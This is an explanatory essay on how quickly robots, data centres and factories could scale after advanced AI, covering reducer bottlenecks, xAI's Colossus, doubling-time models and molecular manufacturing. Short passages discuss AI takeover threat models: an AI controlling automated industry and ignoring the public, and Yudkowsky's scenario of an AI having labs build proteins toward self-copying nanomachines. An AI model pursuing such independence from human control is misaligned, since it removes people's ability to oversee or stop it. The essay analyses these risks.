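Most parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The design in the study uses six planetary reducers, for joints such as the thighs. World output is about 3 million a year, so it could supply

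3 million / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

if nobody else bought any. Another type, the cycloidal reducer, happens to give the same limit, with 2 million made a year and four in each robot. Robots with more dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers or more.

Reducers don't need the clean rooms or nanometre precision of computer chips, so manufacturers can expand production. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 even without a demand shock, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold after one. If the shock came at the end of 2027, they judge that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million would be plausible, and more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Building capacity would take much of 2028, leaving about two years of fast production.

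Elon Musk has set a more ambitious target of 20,000 Optimus humanoids a week by the end of 2027, and Tesla stopped making two car models at its plant in Fremont, California, to free space for them, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*. Twenty thousand a week is about a million a year, or twice what today's entire supply of reducers would support. Musk also warned investors that growth would be slow, and the robots made so far are staying inside Tesla for testing.

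Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, argued that the world could be making a billion humanoids a year within five years, largely by converting car plants. He compared the amounts of material involved: the world makes very roughly 90 million vehicles a year at about 1.5 tonnes each, enough mass for 2 billion robots of 65 kg. But having enough metal does not solve a shortage of parts such as gearboxes. A billion a year is 100 times the top of Epoch's plausible range, mostly because Todd's estimate is based on total mass rather than the supply of the scarcest part.

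### How xAI built Colossus in 122 days

Musk's AI company, xAI, built the West's best-known example of fast construction, the Colossus computer in Memphis, Tennessee. It started with 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the GPUs, announced that the two companies had built the computer and its supporting facility in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived. These figures come from the builders, and the announcement doesn't give a start date for the 122 days. But other reports also indicate that the project moved quickly. Musk chose the site only in June 2024 and switched the machine on in July.

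xAI didn't have to put up a building. It moved into a former Electrolux appliance factory with 750,000 square feet of floor, which was "one of the most sought-after buildings in the country", as a Memphis development official told the local television station WREG. The state of Tennessee had put a $97 million grant into that factory in 2010. MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025), from the city's utility company, records that a large water main and a large gas main already ran along the road. Some of the chips were waiting too, since xAI helped itself to GPUs that NVIDIA had already delivered to Tesla, according to Fortune (2024).

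Electricity was harder to get. The old factory's substation could supply 8 MW, about 5% of the 150 MW that xAI needed to run all 100,000 GPUs at once. xAI brought in generators and large Tesla batteries to fill the gap, according to Fortune's *xAI could have power problems in Memphis* (2025). A full grid supply required an engineering study, improvements to a transmission line, a new substation and a vote by the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal company that generates the region's power. The board agreed in November 2024, on condition that xAI cut its consumption when demand was high, according to LPM's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024). The 150 MW arrived in 2025, long after the computer had started running.

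The fast part was therefore installing and connecting the computers, which was still remarkable. After a data centre's roof is finished, Epoch AI normally allows 150 days to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network before the data centre starts operating.

xAI did something similar at its second site. It bought a Memphis warehouse on 7 March 2025, and by 22 August had installed about 200 MW of cooling, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*. They estimated that Oracle, OpenAI and the builder Crusoe had needed 15 months for as much. For power, xAI bought a disused power station across the state border in Mississippi and filled it with rented gas turbines, and regulators let it run them for up to 12 months without a permit.

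Few builders could copy this, because Colossus depended on resources that happened to be available. In 2025, the firm that rented turbines to xAI owned about 600 MW of them, and xAI was already using roughly 400 MW. A project that started from an empty field would be more like OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which needed a few thousand workers and about two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. For sites that use a gigawatt or more, Epoch gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years, as reported in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

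### What holds up ordinary projects

Getting a grid connection often takes longer than construction. According to *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026), building the shell of an American data centre takes 18 to 24 months in most places, while the average wait for power is four years. The utility has to work out whether the new customer would overload lines or destabilise the grid, and then build whatever is missing. Memphis's utility, MLGW, had to follow a study process dictated by federal regulators, and couldn't connect xAI at the expense of its existing customers.

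Part of the queue for grid connections doesn't represent real demand. American developers have asked for 1,066 GW of connections, equal to about 83% of the capacity of all the country's large power stations, but analysts at Wood Mackenzie expect utilities to commit to only about 28% of it. According to TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?*, many developers file the same project with several utilities to see which is quickest, and others are speculating. When the utility Exelon began asking for financial guarantees, the data-centre demand it considered highly likely fell from 18 GW to 11 GW.

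Builders who generate their own power instead of relying on the grid also face long waits for equipment. Large gas turbines take five to seven years to arrive, according to BIC Magazine's *Navigating the $150B power boom and reality gap*, on top of the long waits for transformers. Most of that time is probably spent waiting for a production slot, so turbine factories would have to expand before the wait fell much.

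Permits can stop a project outright. New Mexico's regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant for Oracle's Project Jupiter, and Oracle responded with a *force majeure* notice, which protects a company that cannot meet a contract because of events beyond its control. In Finland, Google halted work on two data centres after local protests led to an environmental review. The Week's *Data centers* describes both cases, along with a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term.

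Skilled workers are scarce as well. Electricians' average hourly pay in the US is rising by more than 7% a year because data centres, power stations and gas plants all need them. Higher pay can draw electricians from other work within weeks, but a US apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so for a while hiring more electricians for one project delays others.

Builders are tempted to cut commissioning, the testing before full operation, when the rest of a project is late. The FAA's contractor forced a router into service in Arkansas and stopped departures across the country. In a robot factory, haste is more likely to produce thousands of robots with the same faulty joint.

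All these delays make announcements a poor guide to what will be built. Nearly 600 data-centre projects, totalling over 30 GW, were once announced as opening in 2026, but about 200, totalling 10 GW, now look likely to do so, according to SynMax's *Data center construction trends*. SynMax sells such satellite-based forecasts, and technology companies have disputed its warnings about particular sites.

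### What better planning could save

A project opens when its slowest necessary part is ready. Suppose a data centre needs a shell that takes 20 months and a power connection that takes 48, and the developer starts both on the same day. If AI halves the time for the shell, the data centre still opens in month 48. If 12 of the 48 months are studies and paperwork, and AI does them instantly, it opens in month 36. That would be valuable, but it cuts the total time by only a quarter, and doubling the AI's intelligence would not cut it further because the studies and paperwork already take no time.

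AI could help most where people are waiting for information. Better software could spot duplicate requests, run a utility's engineering calculations in hours and redo them whenever a project drops out. It could also schedule crews so that electricians don't arrive before the cables. Some of this needs cooperation more than intelligence, since a developer who files five requests already knows that four are duplicates.

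The largest time savings may come from avoiding slow steps, as xAI did when it found an empty factory and rented turbines. An AI system that could search all of a country's vacant buildings, idle machines and half-used gas mains would probably find many such shortcuts. It might also redesign a robot to use fewer scarce reducers. But each vacant factory can be filled only once, so the advantage shrinks as the building programme grows.

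Physical processes are harder to speed up. Engineers usually rate concrete by its strength after 28 days, although builders can often carry on before then or use a faster-hardening mix. To learn whether a gearbox will survive 5,000 hours of work, engineers must run it for that long, about seven months, or overload it for a shorter time and accept a less certain answer. Simulation reduces the number of such tests, but the first factory for an unfamiliar product will still run into unexpected problems.

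Legal delays are different because a government can remove them overnight. An AI system can write a permit application in minutes, but it can't shorten a public comment period or make the TVA's board meet sooner. Mississippi's regulators saved xAI months by letting the turbines run before issuing a permit. Officials might do this routinely in a war, or in a race that governments regarded as a war.

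*The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, claims that AI-directed human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If that means three years, the whole economy would have to grow faster than wartime Soviet tank production did. Denain and Rivière's evidence makes a tenfold rise look very optimistic for any industry that first needs new factories, but less optimistic for work that existing plants are doing badly.

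Anyone building at this scale would also struggle to hide it. The cooling equipment of a gigawatt data centre is visible from space, and thousands of construction workers know where it is. But people can watch construction for years without stopping it. By late November 2026, 58 GW of data centres were under construction in the United States, nearly as much as the 65 GW already operating, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time*. Voters had just elected politicians who promised to slow construction. Nine states, with 41% of planned capacity, had a governor or governor-elect who had promised or imposed a pause. Most of those promises apply to projects that haven't broken ground, so they will have little effect on the 58 GW already under construction.

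## How fast machines could build more machines

People had to build the wartime tank factories and xAI's data centre, and then staff them. A country can double its stock of machine tools within a few years, but not its number of machinists. Machine tools produce nothing without operators, so there is little point in adding factories much faster than the workforce grows. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), Americans consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment.

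If machines could do every job in the chain, from digging ore to repairing other machines, owners could use the output to build more workers as well as more equipment, because the workers would be machines too. Together these would produce still more of both. Forethought calls this growth an *industrial explosion*. The network of factories would reproduce itself as a whole, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would need to build a copy of itself.

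The idea that machines could quickly build more machines assumes that AI will be able to do both physical work and office work. Binder starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, and argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work when something competent controls them. But Binder also wrote that current systems were not close to AGI, and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

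### A doubling time for factories

Let K be the value of an industry's equipment and buildings, Y the value of what they produce in a year, and δ the share that wears out each year. If the owners turn all the output into new equipment, K grows by the output minus the wear:

dK/dt = Y − δK = (Y/K − δ)K.

As long as Y/K stays the same, this is exponential growth at the rate Y/K − δ, so the doubling time is

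ln 2 / (Y/K − δ),

where ln 2 is about 0.69. A machine shop with $10 million of equipment that makes $6 million of machines a year and loses 10% to wear would double in 0.69 / (0.6 − 0.1), or about 1.4 years.

If the owners reinvest only half the output, Y/K in the formula falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the doubling time rises to about 3.5 years. The doubling time more than doubles because repairs take the same amount of output as before, leaving less than half as much for growth.

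### Forethought's rough estimates

In *The industrial explosion*, which they labelled a rough research note when they published it in May 2025, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect growth in three stages, with AI first directing human workers, then running factories where robots do all the work, and finally controlling nanotechnology.

In the first stage, people might wear cameras and microphones while an AI system tells each of them what to do next. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that this could double output per worker, that better organisation could triple the output of firms, and that office workers who lost their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to about 10.

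The estimate of a threefold gain from better organisation is probably too high. It compares the top firms with the average, but top firms may also have better locations or charge higher prices. Binder reports in the third part of a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), that a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets only about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average one. He attributes about a third of the spread between plants to things that AI could improve, such as management. Doubling the number of manual workers might not double output either, because they would also need more tools and factory space.

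For the second stage, Hadshar and Davidson estimate how long robots and factories would take to double in number. One method compares what American manufacturing produces in a year with the equipment and buildings it uses. They give these as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion, citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), but both figures should be in trillions. The BEA data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* put manufacturing output in 2022 at $2.668 trillion, after subtracting what factories bought from other firms. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces another BEA series, puts manufacturers' fixed assets that year at $5.464 trillion. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because the ratio is the same:

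Y/K = 2.668 / 5.464 ≈ 0.49 per year.

Dividing capital by output gives Forethought's first estimate of the doubling time, about two years. (The essay's summary table has this fraction upside down, but the worked example is right.) This estimate is too long if nothing wears out, because the first new factories can start producing before the last ones are ready. With this compounding, the doubling time is 0.69 / 0.49, or 1.4 years. If 10% of the capital wears out each year, the doubling time rises to 1.8 years.

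Hadshar and Davidson then adjust their estimate of a two-year doubling time. Building factories quickly costs extra, and robots cost money too, but automated factories can run all night. They also think very capable AI managers could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. These adjustments bring their estimate down to a year or less.

The calculation treats manufacturing as if it could supply itself. Factories also need power stations, mines and railways, which the $5.5 trillion leaves out, and much of what they make is food or medicine, which can't be used to build robots. On the other hand, BEA counts intellectual property such as drug research as a fixed asset, and chemical companies, including drug makers, hold 27% of the manufacturing total. A fast-growing robot industry wouldn't need to copy most of that.

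### How soon a robot could pay for itself

The other method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much, and Hadshar and Davidson double this again because the AI would work as well as the best people. The robot would then earn $240,000 a year, so one that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in

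100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months.

They recognise that five months is too short for a doubling time. The $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory, because its owner expects to use it for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots has to double in one year, the number of factories must double too, so the factory charge on each robot becomes ten times as large. Building the factories that fast would also be expensive. These costs become manageable when the doubling time is about two years, so they raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then roughly halve that estimate, assuming that half of a robot's present cost pays for human thinking that AI would do almost for free.

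The final figure is again about a year, though the essay treats this method as less reliable. The same appendix later concludes, somewhat inconsistently, that initial doubling times would probably be "on the order of a few years".

A more basic problem is that the method uses today's wages. The first robot on the market might earn $240,000 a year, but the hundred-millionth would compete with all the others and earn far less. Those earnings also can't buy new robots unless suppliers have gearboxes to sell. Binder calculates an even shorter payback of six weeks for a $30,000 robot that replaces workers costing $30 an hour. Yet in his model the whole economy needs about a year to double, because robots are a small part of what has to be copied.

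### When each doubling takes less time than the last

Companies usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. If robots and factories became twice as easy to make, the same industry could double in size in half the time. Hadshar and Davidson expect the doubling time to halve after every one to five doublings, based on past cost reductions in other industries. Their figure for the economy as a whole is three.

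Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and so on. The total time is

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3 × 2 = 6 years,

however many doublings there are.

| Doublings completed | Time since the start | Size compared with the start | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years | 8 times | 6 months |
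| 6 | 4.5 years | 64 times | 3 months |
| 9 | 5.25 years | 512 times | 6.5 weeks |
| 18 | about 5.9 years | about 260,000 times | 5.7 days |
| 30 | 2 days short of 6 years | about 1 billion times | 9 hours |

No real industry could follow this table to the end. About 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots if each needed as much power as a human body. Fewer than 100,000 existed when Hadshar and Davidson wrote, so about 30 doublings would use up that share of sunlight.

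Construction time would slow growth much sooner. Suppose that output becomes useful equipment only after a delay τ. The industry must then grow from the smaller output it had when construction began, and its growth rate g satisfies

g = a·e^(−gτ),

where a is the growth rate without any delay. If the industry would otherwise double every 12 months, a six-month delay raises this to about 16 months. Now make its machines a hundred times more productive without shortening the delay. The doubling time falls to about seven weeks, which is only a tenfold improvement. To follow the table, engineers would have to speed up construction, transport and testing as much as they speed up production.

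The later rows also depend on a cost trend from ordinary industries continuing through a billionfold expansion. The first three rows are more believable, and even they show an industry becoming 512 times larger in just over five years.

### Counting what every industry buys

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tried to include the mines, power stations and other suppliers that Forethought's manufacturing estimate left out. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American war planners later used it to study how quickly industry could rearm. The entry for aluminium, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining smelters buy for each dollar of metal they produce. Binder used the US tables for 2017, the latest detailed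 set, which cover 402 industries. He combined them with records of the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

An imaginary economy with only two industries, one making machines and the other making electricity, shows how the calculation works. To make $1 of machines a year, the first industry needs $1 of machines and 10 cents of electricity. The second needs $4 of machines to supply $1 of electricity a year. Every $1 of yearly machine output therefore requires $1.40 of machines, with $1 in the factories and 40 cents in the power stations. If nothing wears out and all new machines go back into the two industries, the economy grows at 1/1.4, or about 0.71, per year and doubles in just under a year. Counting only the machines in the factories would give a doubling time of about eight months, which is too short.

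With hundreds of industries, the same accounting takes the form

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and Bx is all the equipment and buildings they must have. If the economy grows at rate g, it has to add gBx of equipment and buildings every year. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest possible g and the mix of industries that achieves it. In that mix every industry grows at the same rate, so none slows the others or produces things nobody needs.

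Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives the results for different scenarios. They all assume that all output is reinvested and that production methods are those of 2017, except that robots and computers do the work.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Robots and computers are free, and factories keep today's hours | 1.1 years |
| Robot bodies cost $30,000 each, and owners also pay for computing | 1.2 years |
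| The same, with robots and computing ten times as expensive | 2.1 years |
| Robot bodies cost $30,000, and factories run day and night | 0.9 years |
| The same, with more expensive mining and energy, and construction delays | 1.2 years |

Today's robots work several times more slowly than people, so an owner might need five or ten of them to replace one worker. Even then, the economy would double in about two years (third row), because most of the capital would still be ordinary machinery and buildings.

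Construction delays also have a limited effect on the doubling time. The last row assumes that building materials wait six months on average before the building is in use, which corresponds to roughly a year of construction because builders deliver materials gradually. With an average wait of two years, and without the more expensive mining, the doubling time is still about 1.5 years.

Binder repeated the calculation with less detailed tables for 18 rich countries. Without Britain and Ireland, whose data looked unreliable, the average was 1.3 years and the slowest country was Germany, at 1.8 years. So the result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of American industry.

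Growth would be slower if people consumed part of the output. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. He evidently means half of what remains after repairs, since that would halve the growth rate and lengthen the doubling time from 10 months to 20. Homes, food and other goods for people would also double every 20 months.

He also considered production methods that would suit robots better. Automated firms wouldn't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. If robots were cheap, it could also make sense to revive older methods that used more labour and fewer machines. By his calculation, the American economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as today's if labour had been free. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that such changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, though he is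 less sure of several of them.

### Why the first doubling would be slow

Von Neumann's growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which the American economy does not. Machinery would have to rise from about 1% of its output to about 17%, and construction from about 5% to almost 20%. In the two-industry example, the current mix would be like starting with plenty of power stations and very few machine factories.

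In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculated the fastest way to get from today's mix to the ideal one without reducing anyone's present consumption. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest important industries to double because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. With factories running day and night and no construction delays, utilities take 2.4 years to double. Realistic delays raise this to about four years, and the next doubling takes about two more. If owners reinvest only 30% of output and construction is slower, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

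The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder notes that the early part of this growth is comparable with Epoch AI's estimates of what robot factories could make, allowing some time to build the first factories.

The agreement is encouraging, but Epoch found the limit in one kind of gearbox, and Binder's tables, even with 402 industries, are not detailed enough to show a shortage of a single part. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suspected that advanced computer chips would be the bottleneck. Binder replied that this seemed unlikely because chips are such a small share of the necessary capital, but he conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry.

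### Tasks that only people can do

Most economists expect AI to add far less to growth, though some of them accept the arithmetic. Trammell and Korinek concluded that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if research were not automated. Much of the disagreement is about whether automation will ever be complete.

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite. They call the tasks that limit the total "weak links". For example, if one human inspector has to taste every meal a restaurant serves, a thousand robot cooks can't raise the number of meals served above the number the inspector can taste.

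Binder replies that people replaced by robots could become inspectors. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. He thinks somebody would probably have automated the last task by then.

This works only if the freed workers can learn the job. Suppose 5 workers in 100 do the task that can't be automated, and only a tenth of the other 95 could learn it. The number who can do it then rises from 5 to about 14, and production levels off at roughly three times its original level. An accountant can learn to pack boxes in a week, but not to adjust the machines that make advanced chips. Binder's reply is therefore strongest for simple manual work that is hard for robots, and weaker for work that requires rare skills.

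The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* casts doubt on growth models in which output rises in proportion to capital. The doubling-time formula also assumes this by treating Y/K as constant. The assumption is reasonable when an industry can copy everything it uses, so that a second factory with its own robots and power station produces as much as the first. It fails when the industry needs something it can't copy, such as good land, rich ore or official approval.

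### Slow adoption and regulation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI would take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations and laws change slowly. Similarly, factories took around 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, since owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods.

Binder answers that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion without preventing it. He expects AI workers to fit into firms more like new staff than like a new kind of machine, and notes that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. But opening a chatbot in a browser is very different from handing a steelworks over to AI, so that comparison is weak evidence of how fast factories would adopt it. A 30-year delay would also give governments a lot of time to prepare.

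His technical series gives a better answer. Most companies wouldn't have to adopt anything, because investors could build a separate, fully automated industry and let it grow. In a simplified model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, investing 13% of national income in such an industry each year doubles the economy's total output in about five years. Investing just 0.1%, or around $30 billion a year for the United States, doubles it in about twelve. The second investment is 130 times smaller, but about seven extra doublings of the industry make up the difference.

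Binder expects government regulation to slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could stop one, because some country would allow it in order to quickly become far richer and better armed than its neighbours. Countries do sometimes refuse profitable technologies for a long time, as most of Europe has with genetically modified crops, but that refusal costs Europe only a little money each year. The cost of refusing an industry that doubled every year would grow with each doubling. The argument is also weaker if only a few countries can make the necessary chips, because they could agree to withhold them.

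Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. Someone who reposted it commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". The comment is fair, because input-output tables can show how fast an automated economy could grow, but not when anyone will automate it or whether voters will allow it.

### Energy, ore and customers

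Mining is only about 1% of American output, so even much more expensive ore would hardly slow growth. Copper is one of the more difficult metals. The average copper content of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and an economy ten times larger would need still poorer deposits. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that mining a tonne of copper would then take about 3.3 times as much equipment. Long before that, manufacturers could switch many cables and motors to aluminium, which is far more abundant.

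Oil is a more serious limit, since quadrupling the economy would use up most of what remains. Running everything on electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants avoids this, but requires building more equipment for the same energy. Binder's estimate of the doubling time then rises to about 1.5 years, and his August article puts it closer to two years than one. Readers objected that his solar estimate included only four hours of battery storage, and he agreed that this wasn't enough.

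A solar industry that powers its own expansion can't grow faster than its panels replace the energy used to make them. With current technology, solar generation takes about 1.6 years to replace all the energy that goes into it, according to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. This alone would keep the doubling time of an all-solar economy above one year. Binder thinks lighter panels, built to last one year instead of 25, could much more quickly replace the energy used to make them, but nobody makes such panels on a large scale yet.

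Another reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy all this output, since few people want a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. After that, people might well prefer leisure or human services to more consumer goods. Another commenter replied that states in an arms race have no such limit, because each wants more weapons than the other has. Military demand, the most dangerous kind, would therefore last longest.

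### What a lead would be worth

If two countries' industries grow at the same rate, the one that starts earlier stays ahead by the number of doublings that fit into its head start. With a doubling time of one year, a two-year head start gives the leader two extra doublings, or "four times the production", as Binder puts it. With a doubling time of 20 months, the same head start gives only about 2.3 times the production. The advantage is smaller still during the first few years, when electricity has not yet doubled, though the leader could already have many more machine factories.

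A country can also gain a lead by consuming less and reinvesting more. If two countries start with equal production and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the production after two years. This gives every government a reason to build more robots than its citizens want, out of fear that a rival will.

Industrial strength has always depended on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so governments have had to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. Binder warns that full automation could turn every country into something like an oil state, whose rulers can ignore the public because their income comes from oil. An AI system that controlled a fully automated industry could ignore the public too. It would have the independence from human infrastructure that Yudkowsky worried about, without needing exotic technology. Hadshar and Davidson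 note that many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure.

People would have years to object to an industry that doubled in size every year. But the industry would probably make many of them richer during that time, and anyone who stopped would fall behind those who continued.

People's control would depend on what the machines still needed from them. If people still ran the electricity supply, they might be able to stop the whole industry, even if they did only a tiny share of the work and had almost no effect on the growth rate. Withholding spare parts or new chips would work much more slowly. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year. If it failed at that rate, half of it would still be working after three and a half to seven years. It might last longer, because part of the measured loss comes from machines becoming outdated rather than breaking.

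## Molecular manufacturing and the physical limits on building speed

An industry of ordinary automated machines would need about a year to double, partly because factories and power stations are large and slow to copy. Molecular manufacturing would use machines too small to see, which would join molecules according to instructions and could build copies of themselves. Nobody has built a working system, but supporters expect doubling times of hours or even minutes, which would make it the fastest form of building anyone has proposed.

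Cells already build with molecular machines. One of these, the ribosome, reads genetic instructions and joins small molecules called amino acids into a chain. The chain folds into a protein, and the protein's shape largely determines what it can do. In 1981 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people who could design proteins could use them to make machinery that positions molecules with atomic precision. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed machines made of much stiffer materials, such as diamond.

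### Yudkowsky's path from proteins to machines

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI system that works out how proteins fold, designs new ones and gets laboratories to make them. The proteins form a crude machine that can follow instructions. The system uses this machine to build a better one, and repeats the process until it has molecular machines that copy themselves. He guessed that this might take "on the order of a week" once the system could solve protein folding. The system in his example thinks a million times faster than a person, so it could do about 19,000 years of human thinking in a week.

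AI has largely achieved the first step, predicting protein structure. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted many structures about as accurately as experiments could measure them. Such programs are less reliable for proteins that change shape while they work, which the moving parts of a molecular machine would have to do.

AI has also become good at designing simple proteins. In 2023 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported using a program called RFdiffusion to design proteins meant to stick to chosen targets. About 19% of the proteins it tested worked, far more than with earlier methods. In 2025 the group described new enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) that could break a particular kind of bond repeatedly. But most of the 2023 designs failed, and the researchers had to make and test them to find out which.

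Nobody has shown the next step, a designed protein machine that builds things to order. In 2022, Baker's group designed protein axles and rings that assembled themselves into something like a rotor, but nothing drove the rotor in a chosen direction. In 2013, chemists at the University of Manchester made an artificial molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order. It couldn't take new instructions, and it took about 12 hours to add each amino acid, while a bacterial ribosome can add about 20 a second.

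No one has demonstrated the last step either, in which molecular machines build better molecular machines. The nearest experiments use microscopes with extremely fine needles. In 2003 researchers in Osaka used one to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another back. The microscope was ordinary laboratory equipment rather than a molecular machine, and it couldn't make another microscope.

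### Why smaller machines can work faster

A hummingbird beats its wings far more often than a swan, partly because short wings have less distance to travel. Drexler's argument in *Nanosystems* extends this down to molecules. Let L be the length of a machine part. The force the part can bear depends on its cross-section, so it grows with L², while the part's mass grows with L³. The greatest acceleration it can survive is therefore proportional to

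L² / L³ = 1/L.

Small parts can speed up and slow down much faster than large ones, but they do so over shorter distances, so both reach about the same top speed. A part one millionth as long therefore finishes each movement in a millionth of the time. If it also handles pieces in proportion to its own size, it processes its own weight in material a million times sooner.

Drexler gives the same factor of about a million in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, but he expects a complete molecular factory to process material at about the rate of final assembly in a conventional plant. To make large products, the factory has to join small pieces into bigger ones, and the last stages need large machinery that moves at an ordinary pace. A system that only had to copy microscopic machines could skip these slow stages, which is why estimates of self-copying times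 are so short.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas cites Drexler's calculation that a molecular factory could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. Freitas estimated a minimum of about 100 seconds for a simpler machine that only copied itself.

Heat makes molecules shake, which is a serious problem for a machine that has to put single atoms in the right place. The typical size of the shaking is

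√(kT/s),

where T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and s is the stiffness that holds the part in place. For a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre at room temperature, this gives 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, roughly a tenth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. Drexler calculates that machines this stiff could make as few as one mistake in 10¹⁵ operations.

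Proteins are much floppier, and natural protein machines are far slower than the machines he has in mind. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second, according to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At about 8 nanometres a step, it covers up to about 1.6 micrometres a second. The arm in Freitas's estimate moves at one centimetre a second, about 6,000 times faster. The scaling argument applies to parts that move freely, but kinesin has to push through liquid and wait for fuel molecules to drift to it. The first machines on Yudkowsky's path would probably have the same handicaps and so be much slower than the machines in *Nanosystems*.

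### What living things show about doubling times

Bacteria show that microscopic machinery can copy itself quickly, and they are better evidence of this than any calculation. The fastest double in 15 to 20 minutes, and others take hours. Ribosomes limit how short these times can be. A bacterial ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids, so linking 20 a second, it needs at least six minutes just to make the protein for another ribosome.

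Forethought expects an industrial explosion to end with nanotechnology, and *The industrial explosion* estimates the speed of this last stage from how fast living things reproduce. It uses animals with brains, which can respond in sophisticated ways to what they sense, because bacteria may be too simple to make the complicated machines that a modern economy needs. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, but they are weak and have very simple brains. Rats, a more cautious guide, take about six weeks. The essay concludes that robots might eventually double their numbers in days or weeks.

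The table shows how long a population of bacteria, flies or rats would take to reach a total weight of one tonne if it never ran out of food. The starting populations are a single bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram, a pair of flies weighing two milligrams and a pair of rats weighing 600 grams. The figure for flies assumes that their population doubles every two days.

| Organism | Doubling time | Doublings to reach one tonne | Total time |
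|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest bacteria | 20 minutes | 60 | 20 hours |
| Fruit flies | 2 days | 29 | 2 months |
| Rats | 6 weeks | 11 | 15 months |

Small organisms need many more doublings to reach the same weight, but they double so fast that they still get there first.

But flies, rats and laboratory bacteria all grow on food that other living things have made. Algae are a fairer comparison for a system that has to supply itself, because they make their own food from sunlight, air and dissolved minerals. *If Anyone Builds It* gives doubling times of 10 to 20 hours for many algae and just over two hours for one recent strain, although algae produce only more algae.

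Biology doesn't set a strict speed limit either, since evolution didn't select rats for rebuilding an economy as fast as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers could do better than evolution because they can redesign a whole system at once, while evolution needs each small change to be useful on its own. They also point out that the forces that keep a protein folded are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. But weak forces let a protein fold by itself in water, and a designer who gave them up would need another way to assemble the parts.

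### Waste heat and the risk of being noticed

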